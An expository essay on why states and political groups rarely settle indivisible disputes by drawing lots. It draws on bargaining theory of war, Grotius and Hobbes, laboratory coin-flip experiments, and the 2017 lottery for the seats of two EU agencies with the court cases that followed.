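# Why states and political groups almost never settle disputes by lottery

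## Why a lottery should be better than a war

In a lottery settlement, the parties to a dispute agree to let a random draw, with odds they state in advance, decide which of them gets the disputed thing. Courts pick jurors by lot, and many countries break tied elections the same way. Between states, and between organised political groups within a state, lottery settlements are extremely rare. States instead negotiate, go to court, fight, or leave the dispute unresolved, sometimes for a century.

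A result in the theory of war makes the rarity of lotteries odd. Under fairly weak assumptions, two states about to fight over an indivisible stake would both do better to draw lots instead, with each side's chance of winning the draw equal to its chance of winning the war. A stake is indivisible if only one side can have it, either because of its physical nature or because the parties see it that way. The usual example is a throne, but a strip of land can also become indivisible once both publics regard accepting half of it as a betrayal.

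### The bargaining range

The modern form of the puzzle comes from the political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. If fighting costs both sides something, then after any war one can describe an outcome that both would have preferred, namely the same final settlement without the dead and the bills. War is in this sense wasteful ex post, after the event. Fearon asked what stops governments, who know this ex ante, before the event, from signing that settlement. (The same two terms fit a draw: ex ante each side has a chance, ex post one side has lost.)

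Fearon treated war as a costly lottery, in which each side wins with some probability and both bear the costs of fighting. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory of size 1, and the winner of a war takes all of it. If A wins with probability p, war is worth p − c(A) to A and 1 − p − c(B) to B, where c(A) and c(B) are each side's cost of fighting relative to the value of the territory. A prefers any peaceful share larger than p − c(A) to war, and B prefers any deal that leaves A with less than p + c(B). Both sides therefore prefer any settlement between those two figures to fighting. This bargaining range has some width because both costs are above zero. In Fearon's example, two players can agree on how to split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so any split that gives each player at least $31 leaves both better off.

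The result rests on three assumptions. First, both states know that there is one true probability that A would win, even if their estimates of it differ. Second, neither state likes gambling for its own sake, so each values getting half for certain at least as highly as an even chance of all or nothing. Third, the sides can divide the thing in dispute at any point they choose.

The assumption about division does not hold when the stake is indivisible. If A must end up with either everything or nothing, both outcomes may lie outside the bargaining range, and then two rational states might fight. Fearon thought this was possible in principle but doubted that it mattered much in practice, because most disputes involve several issues and a state can give way on one in return for another. States can also pay. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President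 McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Fearon added, almost in passing, that where an issue has only two possible outcomes, the states could alternate between them or choose at random.

### The same gamble without the cost

Eleven years later, Robert Powell turned that passing remark into a proof in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). If war destroys a fraction d of the stake's value and A wins with probability p, war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. Drawing lots with the same probabilities is worth p to A and 1 − p to B, which is more than war gives either state whenever d is above zero. Powell calls this draw the equivalent costless lottery. The same reasoning applies to any process, however complicated, that destroys some of the stake's value and ends with either A or B holding it. A draw with the same probabilities gives both states more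 because it avoids the destruction.

The proof also does without any assumption about taste for risk. Fearon had to rule out states that love gambling, because he was comparing a gamble with a sure share. Powell compares two gambles with identical odds, so even a reckless ruler who would spurn a sure half ought to take the draw over the war. (Fearon himself pointed this out to Powell in correspondence.)

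Suppose two states, A and B, dispute an island worth 100 to each. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, and the war destroys a fifth of the island's value. War is therefore worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 to A and 0.4 × 80 = 32 to B. A lottery that gives A a 60% chance and B a 40% chance is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. A gains 12 and B gains 8, which together equal the 20 that the war would have destroyed. The odds do not have to match each side's chance of winning the war, because both states do better than war with any lottery in the bargaining range, where A's chance is between 48% and 68%.

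A lottery is useful only when the parties can neither divide the stakes nor sell them. If the two states can use money, A could take the island and pay B between 32 and 52, in instalments that stop if B attacks. Both would do better than in a war, without running any risk.

Powell concluded that indivisibility does not explain war. Some agreement better than fighting always exists, but the states have no way to hold each other to it. They face a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but at least one would later gain by breaking it. Later theorists have adopted this reading. In *Stall Wars*, Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020) mention a weighted coin flip as the way to resolve an indivisible dispute, but add that it is not credible.

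### Where the result gives out

First, the two sides must roughly agree on who would win. Powell's proof assumes this. Nobody in his model has private information, so both states assign the same probability p to A's victory. Suppose A puts its own chances at 80% and B puts its own at 70%. If war would destroy a fifth of a prize worth 100, fighting looks worth 64 to A and 56 to B. A will want at least a 64% chance in the draw and B will want at least 56%. No lottery can satisfy both, because those chances add up to 120%. Both states can be somewhat optimistic and still find odds that suit them, as long as their two estimates add up to less than 125%.

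Fearon argued that fully rational states with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so if their estimates differ, one side must know something that the other does not, such as the state of its army or its plans. Talking does not easily close the gap, because each side has a motive to exaggerate its strength. Both sides would have the same motive when negotiating the odds of a lottery, since every percentage point that A gained by bluffing would raise its chance of winning the draw. A plain coin toss avoids this bargaining, and it would work for the island because 50% falls between 48% and 68%. If A's chance of winning a war had been 0.7, however, war would have been worth 56 to A, and A would have been right to refuse the coin toss.

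A harder problem comes after the draw. If B loses and obeys the result, it gets nothing. But B's army is unchanged, and going to war is still worth 32 to B.

| Value of the island to each state | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| War | 48 | 32 |
| Draw at 60 to 40, if the loser obeys | 60 | 40 |
| Having lost the draw, and obeying | 0 | 0 |
| Having lost the draw, and fighting | 48 | 32 |

Both states can work this out beforehand. If the loser is going to attack, the draw only postpones the war, and it is worth 48 to one state and 32 to the other, the same as war without a draw. Powell compares this to arbitration. The parties to a contract save the cost of a lawsuit by going to an arbitrator, but only if the loser cannot ignore the award.

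A division of the island would not have this weakness. If A got 60% and B got 40%, neither would gain by attacking, because 60 is more than 48 and 40 is more than 32. The lottery gives them the same shares on average, but after the draw one state has the whole island and the other has nothing to lose. Powell is right that a better agreement always exists, but the commitment problem in the island example arises because nobody can divide the island.

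A penalty for breaking the agreement would solve this problem if it were greater than 48 for A or 32 for B, whichever lost the draw. An outside power might impose one, or the loser might forfeit trade or other deals that it values. War needs no such penalty in Powell's basic model, because the winner eliminates the loser, whereas the loser of a lottery stays armed. Real wars seldom eliminate the loser. They also unfold over time, and the sides take ground and learn about each other as they fight, as India and Pakistan did in Kashmir between 1947 and 1949.

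### The advantage of the possessor

The argument so far compares the lottery only with war, but a state that already holds the island can also refuse the draw and see what happens.

Let B be in possession, and let q be the probability that a refusal brings war. If no war comes, B keeps an island worth 100. If war comes, B's position is worth 32. Refusing is therefore worth

100(1 − q) + 32q = 100 − 68q.

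Accepting the draw is worth 40 to B. B should accept only if 40 is more than 100 − 68q, so q must be above 60/68, or about 88%. Unless B is nearly certain that A will attack, it does better to refuse the draw. Offering A worse odds lowers this threshold somewhat. A would accept a chance of winning as low as 48% in place of a war, and at those odds B's threshold is 48/68, or about 71%.

A more destructive war lowers the threshold less than one might expect. In general, for a draw at battlefield odds, q must exceed p / (p + d(1 − p)). Even if war destroyed the island's entire value (d = 1), the threshold would still be 60%. Only losses beyond the island itself, such as bombed cities or the fall of the government, can bring it below that.

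In Powell's model, B has no such doubts. Powell calls a state dissatisfied if it prefers fighting to the status quo. A is dissatisfied because it holds nothing and could get 48 by fighting. B knows all the figures, so it knows that a flat refusal means war. Actual possessors don't know this about their rivals. A government that has sat through decades of protests from a neighbour has good reason to put q far below 88%. A fair number of disputes probably go without a lottery simply because one side already had the thing and did not believe it would have to fight for it.

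Possession can be worth something even when war is certain, because the holder often keeps the prize while the fighting lasts. Spaniel and colleagues built a model around this possibility. Their opening case is the Tamil Tigers, who lost the Sri Lankan civil war after a quarter of a century but governed territory for more than two decades of it. In the island example, suppose that a war would take years and that B would hold the island throughout. Half of the island's value to B falls within those years, but only a tenth of its value to A, who is more patient. Before any costs, fighting is worth 70 to B (50 plus a 40% chance of the other 50) and 54 to A (a 60% chance of 90), for a total of 124. Unless the two sides' costs of fighting total at least 24, no draw held today can satisfy both.

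If the two states were equally patient, both would accept a lottery at some odds, though the odds would have to be much more favorable to B than 60 to 40. Even with B less patient, they could agree to let B keep the island for as long as the war would have lasted and then draw lots. But when the time came, an impatient B would have every reason to back out and fight to keep the island for a few more years. A would foresee this and refuse to wait.

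### Mafia contracts and alternating kings

Citing Diego Gambetta's study of the Sicilian Mafia, Fearon reports that Mafia dons have apparently avoided internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among the families. Like states, Mafia families cannot go to court when a loser rejects the result. Such draws can hold, probably because new contracts keep coming up, and a family that overturned one draw would risk its place in all the later ones. A dispute over the island lacks this penalty because the island would be allocated only once.

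Fearon's other example is the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, which began with a quarrel about who should be the next king of Spain. He surmises, very plausibly, that nobody thought of letting the candidates take turns, year by year or in some other proportion, which would have been something close to a lottery. Alternating kings was physically possible, but Fearon thinks it would have violated so many conventions that nobody could have made it work at home. Land has a similar history. Princes often bought, sold and partitioned it, but leaders after the rise of nationalism could no longer do so as easily. Fearon concluded that when an issue is indivisible in practice, the cause probably lies in domestic politics and not in the issue itself.

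He did not follow this up, since his article treats each state as a single actor. Powell partly fills this gap with a model in which a state consists of a faction in power and a faction out of it. The model needs little adjustment to fit the island. Suppose that A's government has a 50% chance of staying in office if it settles, and a 90% chance if it fights and wins. Whoever governs gets 80% of what the country gets, and the opposition gets the rest. The draw is worth 60 to the country, and the government can expect half of that, or 30. War is worth only 48 to the country, but the government can expect 74% of it, or about 35.5. So the government fights, and the country is 12 worse off. Giving A better odds in the draw would not solve the problem, because its government would now want a chance of at least 71%, and B gains nothing from a draw that gives A more than 68%.

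The numbers are invented. The mechanism works only if winning a war improves a government's chances of staying in office much more than a peaceful settlement does, and if the rewards of holding office are large.

### Hobbes and Grotius

Drawing lots instead of fighting is an old recommendation. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, in *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), listed three ways for independent nations to settle disputed rights without war: conference, arbitration and lot. The list is in book II, in the chapter *On Doubtful Causes*, where Grotius cites Solomon and the Greek orator Dio Chrysostom in support of drawing lots. A page later, he gives the rule that when two claims are equal, the possessor's prevails.

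In book III Grotius narrows the advice. A ruler may settle by lot only matters over which he has full power, and his duty to protect his subjects' lives and rights is too great to gamble with. Grotius makes an exception for a state that is unjustly attacked and has no hope of resisting, since it exchanges a certain danger for an uncertain one. He also holds that a king who stakes his realm on a duel needs the people's consent, unless the kingdom is his own patrimony. On arbitration, he argues that kings must abide by the award, just or unjust, because no higher power can undo their promises. Powell also assumes that no higher power stands over the parties, but expects the loser to comply only if it wants to.

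Thomas Hobbes, in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), made the lot a law of nature. When people can neither divide a thing nor enjoy it in common, he wrote, equity requires them to draw lots for it, or to take turns and draw for the first turn, because he could imagine no other way of treating them equally. He distinguished an "arbitrary" lot, in which the competitors agree on a draw, from a "natural" lot, which is decided by who was born first or who seized the thing first. On this second ground he awarded such things to the first possessor, which implies that the side in possession has often already won the lottery. Like Powell, he had little hope for unenforced promises, and wrote in chapter 17 that "covenants, without the sword, are but words".

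### Seven explanations

Possession, clashing estimates and the loser's army already account for a good deal. They do not account for everything, because there are disputes in which nobody holds the prize, or in which war is plainly coming, and the parties still do not draw. Several of the remaining explanations turn on a distinction that the island example mostly ignores, between the principal, the party whose interests are at stake, and the delegate, the person or AI system that acts for it. The candidates are these:

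- Leaders fear blame. A leader who gambles away a province may pay an audience cost, the price a leader pays at home for backing down or for a visible failure, and may pay less for losing the same province in battle.
- Someone else has to ratify the result. A veto player is a person or body whose consent an agreement needs in order to take effect, such as a parliament or an army command. One that gives or withholds its consent after the draw already knows who has lost.
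- People demand reasons for a decision that matters, and a draw supplies none; the social theorist Jon Elster has written at length about this reluctance to let chance decide.
- The stake touches a sacred value, one that its holders refuse to trade for money or other material goods. To such people even a favourable chance of winning may look like an offer to sell.
- A state that agrees to draw may damage its reputation for resolve, meaning others' belief that it will fight rather than concede, and so invite the next claimant.
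- The loser can refuse to comply, as Argentina did when it rejected a binding award over the Beagle Channel in 1978.
- War differs from a lottery in ways that matter to the parties. It takes time, it changes who holds what along the way, it shows each side how strong the other is, and it can leave the loser unable to try again.

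## Coin flips in laboratory conflicts

Most of these explanations involve a leader who could lose office, a public, a parliament or a watching rival, none of which is present in a laboratory. In *When Parity Promotes Peace*, Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2013) let pairs of anonymous students either fight over a prize or toss a coin for it, and nobody asked the students to justify their choice.

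Two players competed for a prize of 100 francs in laboratory money, which only one could win. At the start of each round, both said whether they wanted to flip a fair computerised coin. If both said yes, the coin decided the winner and the result was binding. If either said no, they had to fight. Each player spent between 0 and 100 francs on lottery tickets, and the computer drew one ticket to pick the winner. Neither got their money back. The fight was therefore a costly lottery in which the players chose how much to spend, and their spending determined the odds.

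### What a fight is worth

Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who developed the model in 1980. Suppose that A bids x and B bids y for a prize worth v, and that a franc buys the same number of tickets for both. A's chance of winning is A's share of the total, x/(x + y), so A can expect

v · x/(x + y) − x.

If A bids x francs and B bids y for a prize of v, one more franc from A raises A's expected winnings by v · y/(x + y)². A should keep raising the bid until that gain falls to one franc. B should do the same, with x in the numerator instead of y. Both conditions hold only when x = y = v/4, so equal rivals each spend a quarter of the prize, win half the time, and gain a quarter of the prize on average. With a prize of 100, each player can expect 25 from a fight, compared with 50 from a coin flip.

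Now suppose that A is stronger, and that each of A's francs buys k times as many tickets as one of B's. The same steps again lead to equal bids, so A's chance of winning is p = k/(k + 1). Each player bids p(1 − p)v, which leaves A with

pv − p(1 − p)v = p²v.

A fair coin flip is worth v/2, so A should refuse it when p² is more than one half, which happens when p is above about 71%. B should always accept the coin flip because B can never expect more than a quarter of the prize from a fight.

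Kimbrough and colleagues chose strengths on either side of this threshold. In some pairs, the stronger player's francs bought four times as many tickets, so p was 0.8. A fight was worth 64 to the stronger player and 4 to the weaker one, so the stronger player should have refused the coin flip. In other pairs, the ratio was 3 to 2, so p was 0.6. A fight was worth 36 to the stronger player and 16 to the weaker one, so both should have accepted.

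In the 4-to-1 pairs, the problem was the coin's even odds. Both players would have preferred a draw to a fight if it gave the stronger player between a 64% and a 96% chance of winning. An 80-20 draw, Powell's equivalent costless lottery, would have been worth 80 to the stronger player and 20 to the weaker. Kimbrough and colleagues point out that a coin both players prefer to fighting always exists, but they tested only a fair one.

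The threshold for refusing a coin toss also depends on how wasteful the fight is. A 70% favourite was right to refuse one in the island dispute because war there was less wasteful. In a Tullock contest for a prize of 100, the two players together spend 42, leaving the same favourite with an expected 49. A coin toss is worth 50, so the favourite should just about accept. Well-matched rivals spend the most on fighting, so a fair coin saves the most when both sides have reason to accept it.

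### What 180 students did

The players were 180 students at a private American university. Of these, 88 could use the coin, while the other 92 had to fight in every round and served as a baseline. Everyone played 30 rounds, the first 15 with one partner and the rest with another, and the stronger and weaker players swapped roles halfway. The experimenters then picked four rounds at random and paid out the winnings at 25 francs to the dollar, so the prize in a paid round was worth $4. Students earned an average of $24.90 for an hour, including a $20 participation fee.

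| | Stronger player's francs count 4 to 1 | Stronger player's francs count 3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of rounds with a fight | 100% | 0% |
| Actual share of rounds with a fight | 63% | 40% |
| Stronger player refused the coin | 60% | 33% |
| Weaker player refused the coin | 6% | 13% |
| Predicted bid in a fight, each player | 16 | 24 |
| Actual bid in a fight, stronger / weaker | 17.8 / 19.7 | 31.8 / 28.4 |
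| Prize minus both bids, no coin available | 54.8 | 44.9 |
| Prize minus both bids, coin available | 76.1 | 75.8 |

Pairs used the coin in 37% of rounds when the players were very unequal and in 60% when they were nearly equal. The model predicts 0% and 100%, so the difference is in the predicted direction but much smaller. Stronger players in the 4-to-1 pairs accepted the coin in two rounds out of five, although fighting should have paid them more. Stronger players in the 3-to-2 pairs rejected it a third of the time, and when they fought they kept about 32 francs on average, compared with the 50 they would have received from the coin.

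Part of this is probably carelessness, since mistakes cost little. In theory, the wrong choice cost the stronger player 14 francs in either kind of pair, worth 56 cents if the round was one of the four that counted, or about 7 cents per round on average. When the predicted rate is 100% or 0%, mistakes can also move the result in only one direction. Over the 30 rounds, stronger players in the 4-to-1 pairs refused the coin flip more and more often, which is consistent with learning. There was no clear trend in the 3-to-2 pairs.

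Kimbrough and colleagues doubt that players' preferences explain the rest. Players who disliked risk or inequality would have fought too little in both kinds of pair, and spiteful players would have fought too much in both. This argument seems hasty because it assumes that all the players were alike. A mix of cautious or fair-minded students and students who enjoyed beating a stranger could produce too little fighting in one kind of pair and too much in the other. Other studies provide evidence for both types. In 28 of 30 contest experiments that Sheremeta reviewed, players spent more on fighting than the theory predicts, and one common explanation is that people like to win. Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, found that many subjects compromised even when conflict would have paid them more.

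### When the loser could ignore the coin

A lottery for the island fails because the loser still has an army and can fight anyway. The binding coin flip removed that problem, and *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013) reintroduced it. In this experiment, 198 students played in pairs. The two players in each pair were equally strong, and either could reject the result of the coin flip and start a fight. A loser who accepted the result got nothing, while one who fought could expect 25 francs, so in theory no loser should have accepted.

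The experimenters divided the students into three groups. The first group saw the result of a coin flip in every round whether they wanted it or not. In the second, the computer flipped the coin only if both players asked for it. In the third, both players also had to ask, and each then paid 5 francs for the flip.

| | Automatic flip | Free flip on request | Flip on request for 5 francs each |
|---|---|---|---|
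| Rounds in which the pair saw a flip | 100% | 71% | 26% |
| Losers who accepted the result | 58% | 61% | 78% |
| Rounds settled without a fight | 54% | 41% | 20% |
| Average bid in a fight | 28.6 | 24.6 | 18.6 |

Most losers accepted the result of the coin flip, though they were free to ignore it. Pairs varied a good deal, however, and one pair with the free coin asked for a flip in every round and never abided by the result.

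The most likely reason for the compliance is that each student faced the same partner for all 30 rounds. Accepting a loss costs the loser 25 francs now, the value of the fight they give up. If accepting it keeps the pair tossing coins, every later round is worth 50 francs instead of 25, so two more peaceful rounds more than repay the loss. Sicilian Mafia families had the same reason to respect their draws for construction contracts. In theory, this reasoning fails when everyone knows which round is the last, because nobody has a reason to accept a loss in round 30, so nobody has one in round 29, and so on back to the start. People seldom reason that far back, but behaviour did change near the end, and Kimbrough and colleagues excluded the first four rounds and the final round from these figures.

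Charging for the coin flip raised compliance among the pairs that used it. Kimbrough and colleagues think that paying the fee showed a willingness to cooperate, and that players who meant to cheat were less likely to pay. They found no extra compliance when the flip was optional but free, which counts against the idea that people obey a procedure because they chose it. But the fee deterred so many pairs from using the coin that four rounds in five ended in a fight.

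Five pairs who never paid for the coin flip kept more than 90 of the 100 francs between them in an average round by bidding very little in their contests. That is more than they could have kept by paying the fee every time. If both players bid 1 franc, each has an even chance of the prize and the pair wastes only 2 francs, so the contest is almost a free coin flip. These pairs were in effect settling by lottery, and the arrangement lasted only because neither player took advantage of the other's low bid.

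### From students to states

The students had no constituents, office or homeland at stake, and they often accepted chance. Weaker players agreed to a binding coin flip about nine times in ten. Stronger players agreed two times in three when agreeing was in their interest, and fairly often when it was not. A general aversion to chance does not seem to stop people from using a coin flip to divide small sums in private, whatever they tell pollsters about using one for public decisions.

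Kimbrough and colleagues suggest a historical parallel in the oracle at Delphi, whose answers they treat as random. They argue that Greek city-states of similar strength had an interest in abiding by such a device, and that the oracle lost its political role as Greece became unified. But their example, a dispute between Athens and Sparta, is hypothetical. A city that believed Apollo had answered its question also had a reason to obey that a coin flip would not give it, and would not have thought it was accepting a lottery.

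Laboratory conditions made the coin flip easier to accept than a real draw would be. Nobody held the prize beforehand, and a refusal always led to a fight, so no player could gain by refusing the flip and keeping the prize, as the possessor of the island could. Each player also knew exactly how strong the other was, so they could not disagree about who was likely to win.

Repetition helped too, because thirty coin flips come close to dividing the prizes equally. A player has about a 96% chance of winning between 10 and 20 of them. A state that draws lots for a province does it only once. The rounds in these experiments also started afresh, whereas the winner of a war may be stronger for decades. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) studied disputes in which fighting changes the rivals' later positions, and found that subjects chose risky conflict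 more often as the future became more important.

Neither student had a better claim to the money, either. Kimbrough and Sheremeta ran a related experiment with side-payments instead of a coin (*Why Can't We Be Friends?*). Pairs were 44% more likely to avoid conflict when the players had earned their roles than when the experimenters assigned them at random. A claim that both sides recognise may therefore make peace easier. States more often have rival claims, with each state considering its own obvious, and neither experiment tested that situation.

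The laboratory setting biases the results in both directions. Players who lose a fight lose only a few dollars, and some seem to enjoy fighting, so a government facing a real war has a much stronger reason to look for an alternative. But the experimenters offered the students a coin flip with fixed odds, and the students only had to say yes or no. In a dispute between states, somebody has to propose the draw and persuade the other side that the proposal is serious.

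## The 2017 draw for two European Union agencies

In 2017, European governments agreed to draw lots as a last resort when choosing new homes for two European Union agencies, which had to leave London because Britain was leaving the Union. The European Medicines Agency evaluates medicines for the whole Union, and the European Banking Authority drafts common rules for banks. On 20 November 2017, ministers from the 27 remaining states voted on where each agency should go. Agence Europe's *Amsterdam inherits European Medicines Agency and Paris gets European Banking Authority* reports that both votes ended in a tie between two finalists and that the ministers then drew lots. Amsterdam beat Milan to the medicines agency, and Paris beat Dublin to the banking authority.

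Both agencies were worth hosting. The medicines agency had 890 staff in 2015, and its 564 meetings that year brought in about 36,000 visitors. The banking authority had 170 staff. Two cities could not easily have shared either agency, because the governments wanted both to keep working without interruption through the move. The governments did spread the benefits a little by ruling that the state that won the medicines agency could not also win the banking authority.

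### Three rounds, then lots

The presidents of the European Council and the European Commission proposed the rules, and all 27 heads of state or government endorsed them on 22 June 2017, five months before the vote. The Council of the EU's *Procedure leading up to a decision on the relocation* (2017) allowed each state to offer one city per agency. The Commission, the EU's executive, assessed the offers against six criteria, including flight connections, schools for the children of staff and jobs for their spouses. The criteria carried no weights, so the ministers could use the assessment but still had to choose the winners themselves.

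The ministers voted by secret ballot. In the first round, each state gave three points to its favourite offer, two to its second choice and one to its third. A city that 14 states ranked first would have won at once. Otherwise the top three went into a second round, in which each state had one vote and a city needed 14 to win. If none reached 14, the top two met in a third round. If they tied, Estonia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, would draw lots between them. The governments agreed in advance to respect the outcome. *Amsterdam wins battle to host EU medicines agency after Brexit* (2017) reports that one diplomat told AFP his country had studied game theory to prepare.

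| Medicines agency | Milan | Amsterdam | Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round (points) | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Second round (votes) | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Third round (votes) | 13 | 13 | – |
| Lots | Lost | Won | – |

The Council gave no official account of the rounds, according to Baczynska's *Amsterdam to host EU drug agency in lucky-dip thriller*, so these numbers come from press reports. The points are from Pharma Manufacturing's *Amsterdam Beats Out Milan in EMA HQ Tie-Breaker* (2017), the second-round votes from The Independent, and the final score from JD Supra, a legal news site.

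Milan led throughout, but never by much. The 27 states had 162 points to give in the first round, and Milan's 25 were about 15% of them. When Copenhagen dropped out, Amsterdam gained four votes and Milan gained one. Matti Maasikas, the Estonian minister in the chair, then drew the lots, as BioWorld reports. (Early accounts of a coin toss were wrong, according to a correction in ANSA's *Amsterdam gets EMA* (2017).)

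When 27 states choose between two cities, they can tie only if somebody abstains, and one minister did. JD Supra suggested it might have been the minister from Slovakia, whose capital, Bratislava, had started the day as the favourite but gone out in the first round. The abstaining minister could have decided the result by voting for either city. At least one state must also have not cast a valid vote in the final round for the banking authority, since Paris and Dublin tied as well.

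### A promise made before anyone knew who would need it

In June 2017, Italy could not have known that it would be in a draw. The deadline for offers was still weeks away, 19 cities would compete for the medicines agency, and with 27 states voting, two finalists could tie only if at least one state abstained. Even if one state abstained and each of the other 26 was equally likely to back either finalist, the chance of a tie was only about 15%. Accepting the tie-break therefore carried very little risk for each government. In return, they got a procedure that was certain to produce a decision, which they needed because the agencies had to leave London by the end of March 2019.

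The same offer would have looked much worse to Italy on the day of the vote. Suppose that someone had proposed a coin toss after the second round, when Milan led Amsterdam by 12 votes to 9 and Copenhagen's five supporters had to choose again. If each of the five was equally likely to go either way, and everyone else voted as before, then:

- with two or more of the five, Milan would win outright (probability 26/32);
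- with exactly one, it would tie and go to lots (5/32);
- with none, it would lose (1/32).

If a tie counts as half a win, Milan's chance of winning was about 89%, so Italy should have refused a coin toss, just as the stronger players in the 4-to-1 laboratory pairs should have. This probably overstates Milan's chance, because supporters of one northern city may well have preferred another, and four of the five votes went to Amsterdam. But Milan had led both rounds, and Italy would have had to be very pessimistic about those five votes to prefer even odds.

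By voting first, the governments also avoided the argument about odds that A and B would have had over the island. They drew lots only when two cities had equal support in the vote, so nobody had a good case for odds other than 50-50.

### Bad luck as an excuse

Sandro Gozi, Italy's minister for EU affairs, brought up the draw himself, though he should have wanted to avoid the subject if voters punish leaders who gamble and lose. "It's like losing a final on penalties," he told reporters, according to Baczynska. A football team that loses on penalties has at least tied with its opponent, and its supporters often call it unlucky. The comparison made Milan's defeat a matter of luck and drew attention away from the one extra vote that would have won the city the agency outright.

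Barcelona also bid for the medicines agency and was eliminated in the first round. Agence Europe reports that the Spanish press immediately blamed the Catalan crisis, the region's attempt to secede from Spain that autumn. When a city loses a vote, journalists can ask why it failed to persuade enough governments. Milan had not persuaded enough governments either, but its defeat could be explained more simply by its loss in the draw.

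So a draw can protect leaders from blame as well as expose them to it. Gozi's remark is evidence that the excuse was available, but not of how many Italians accepted it. Luca Pani, a former head of Italy's medicines agency, expressed disbelief on Twitter that anyone would choose the site this way.

Two features of the case made the excuse easier to use than it would be in most disputes between states. Italy had never had the agency, so its government had not risked anything Italians already had. The draw also followed a tied vote in which Milan had done well. A prime minister who offered to draw lots for a province would have no such vote to point to and would have publicly chosen the gamble. The case counts against the idea that losing by lot is always worse for a leader than losing some other way. It is much weaker evidence about territorial disputes, where publics may punish leaders severely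 for losing, as the conflict between Thailand and Cambodia suggests.

The Italian government had an excuse, but it still challenged the result in court. A government worried about blame might sue even with a poor case, to show voters that it is still fighting.

### What Italy and Milan argued

By the end of January 2018, Italy had asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, to annul a decision that Italy had promised to respect. Agence Europe's *Medicines Agency* reported that the city of Milan had filed a separate case in the General Court, the court below it.

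Milan objected mainly to the draw itself. According to the General Court of the EU's *Notices for publication in the OJ nº T-46/18* (2018), the city argued that the procedure was meant to find the best offer by technical assessment, and that drawing lots conflicted with that aim. It later called the method arbitrary and a misuse of powers. It also complained that nobody had kept minutes of the voting, and that the ministers had broken a rule about 30-minute breaks between rounds.

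Italy's requests went further. According to Bobek (2021), in *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek*, Italy wanted the Court to order the Netherlands to hand over information proving that Amsterdam was suitable, and to award the seat to Milan. (Michal Bobek was one of the Court's advocates general, who advise the judges before they rule.)

Milan's objection had some merit, because the governments had drawn up six criteria and had the Commission assess every offer, then left the final choice to chance. But 26 ministers had split evenly after seeing the same assessment, so the criteria probably could not have settled the choice. The Italian government had also approved the tie-break in June 2017, when it could have objected to lots without seeming to be a bad loser.

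In July 2018, the vice-president of the Court refused Milan's request to suspend the decision while the case went on. That November, the European Parliament and the Council passed a regulation that fixed the agency's seat in Amsterdam. Italy and Milan then sued over the regulation too, which brought the total to four lawsuits.

### Why the suits failed

The Court of Justice dismissed all four on 14 July 2022, for reasons that had little to do with drawing lots. It first considered who had the power to choose the seat. The EU treaties let governments choose the seats of the Union's "institutions" by common accord. In the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 14 July 2022* (2022), the judges held that this word covers a fixed list of bodies, such as the Parliament and the Commission, that excludes agencies. The EU legislature, here the Parliament and the Council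 acting together, therefore had the power to choose an agency's seat.

The ministers' decision of November 2017 was therefore a political agreement with no binding legal effect. The ministers had also acted as representatives of their states, not as the Council, and the Court can annul only the acts of EU bodies, so the first two suits failed.

The suits against the regulation failed because the Court found no legal connection between the regulation and the draw. Even if the ministers had chosen Amsterdam unlawfully, the regulation would still stand, since the Parliament and the Council had the power to choose Amsterdam themselves. Italy and Milan argued that the Parliament had merely approved the result of the draw. The judges disagreed, because members of the Parliament had proposed amendments to move the seat to Milan, and the Parliament had voted them down. The Court of Justice of the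 EU's *Fixation du siège de l’EMA et de l’ELA* (2022) also makes clear that the Parliament had been free to reject Amsterdam.

Italy had argued that governments had no power to choose an agency's seat. The Court agreed and therefore ruled against Italy, since a draw with no legal force could not be annulled. The judges made each of the main parties pay its own costs because practice and opinion about who had the power had varied.

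The Court never decided whether lots are a lawful way to choose an agency's seat. Bobek had raised the subject in a second opinion on the same day as the first. That opinion, *Italy v Council and Parliament (Siège de l’Agence européenne des médicaments)*, begins "Law does not like taking chances" (Bobek, 2021). He granted that a draw can be impartial and cheap, but thought that people want more from a legal decision than an outcome, including someone accountable for it and a way to have it reviewed.

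### Why Amsterdam kept the agency

Under the ruling, the promise of June 2017 had no legal force, so the law alone does not explain why the result of the draw held.

The result held partly because Italy, the loser, had little to gain by resisting. B could still go to war after losing the draw for the island, but force was out of the question for Italy, which could only sue. Suing took little effort, so Italy did, but the lawsuit did not delay the move. Even a complete victory would not have given Italy the agency. The Court of Justice of the EU noted that annulling the regulation would have restarted the legislative procedure, with Milan as one possible choice. By the time the judges ruled, the agency's legal seat had been in Amsterdam for more than three years. Italy also had far more at stake in the Union as a whole than in any one agency.

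The European Parliament was a more serious threat to the result because it could veto the choice after the draw. In an October 2018 statement recorded by the Council of the EU, the Parliament objected that the ministers had concluded the choice by drawing lots "despite it being such an important decision". It approved Amsterdam anyway, and later told the Court that its main concern was to keep the agency's public health work going through the move.

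Most members of the Parliament came from neither Italy nor the Netherlands, so they had little reason to reopen a choice that had gone against Italy. Italy could not block the regulation in the Council on its own, because such a law needs only a qualified majority of governments. The result might not have survived if it had needed the Italian parliament's consent.

Italy would also need its neighbours' votes again. The EU has awarded several more agency seats since 2017, and in 2024 Rome was a candidate for one of them.

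Britain hosted both agencies but was giving them up by leaving the Union, so no finalist already had an agency it could keep by refusing to draw. Delay would have hurt everyone, since a medicines regulator without a seat in the Union could not have done its job properly.

### Tie-breaks for later seats

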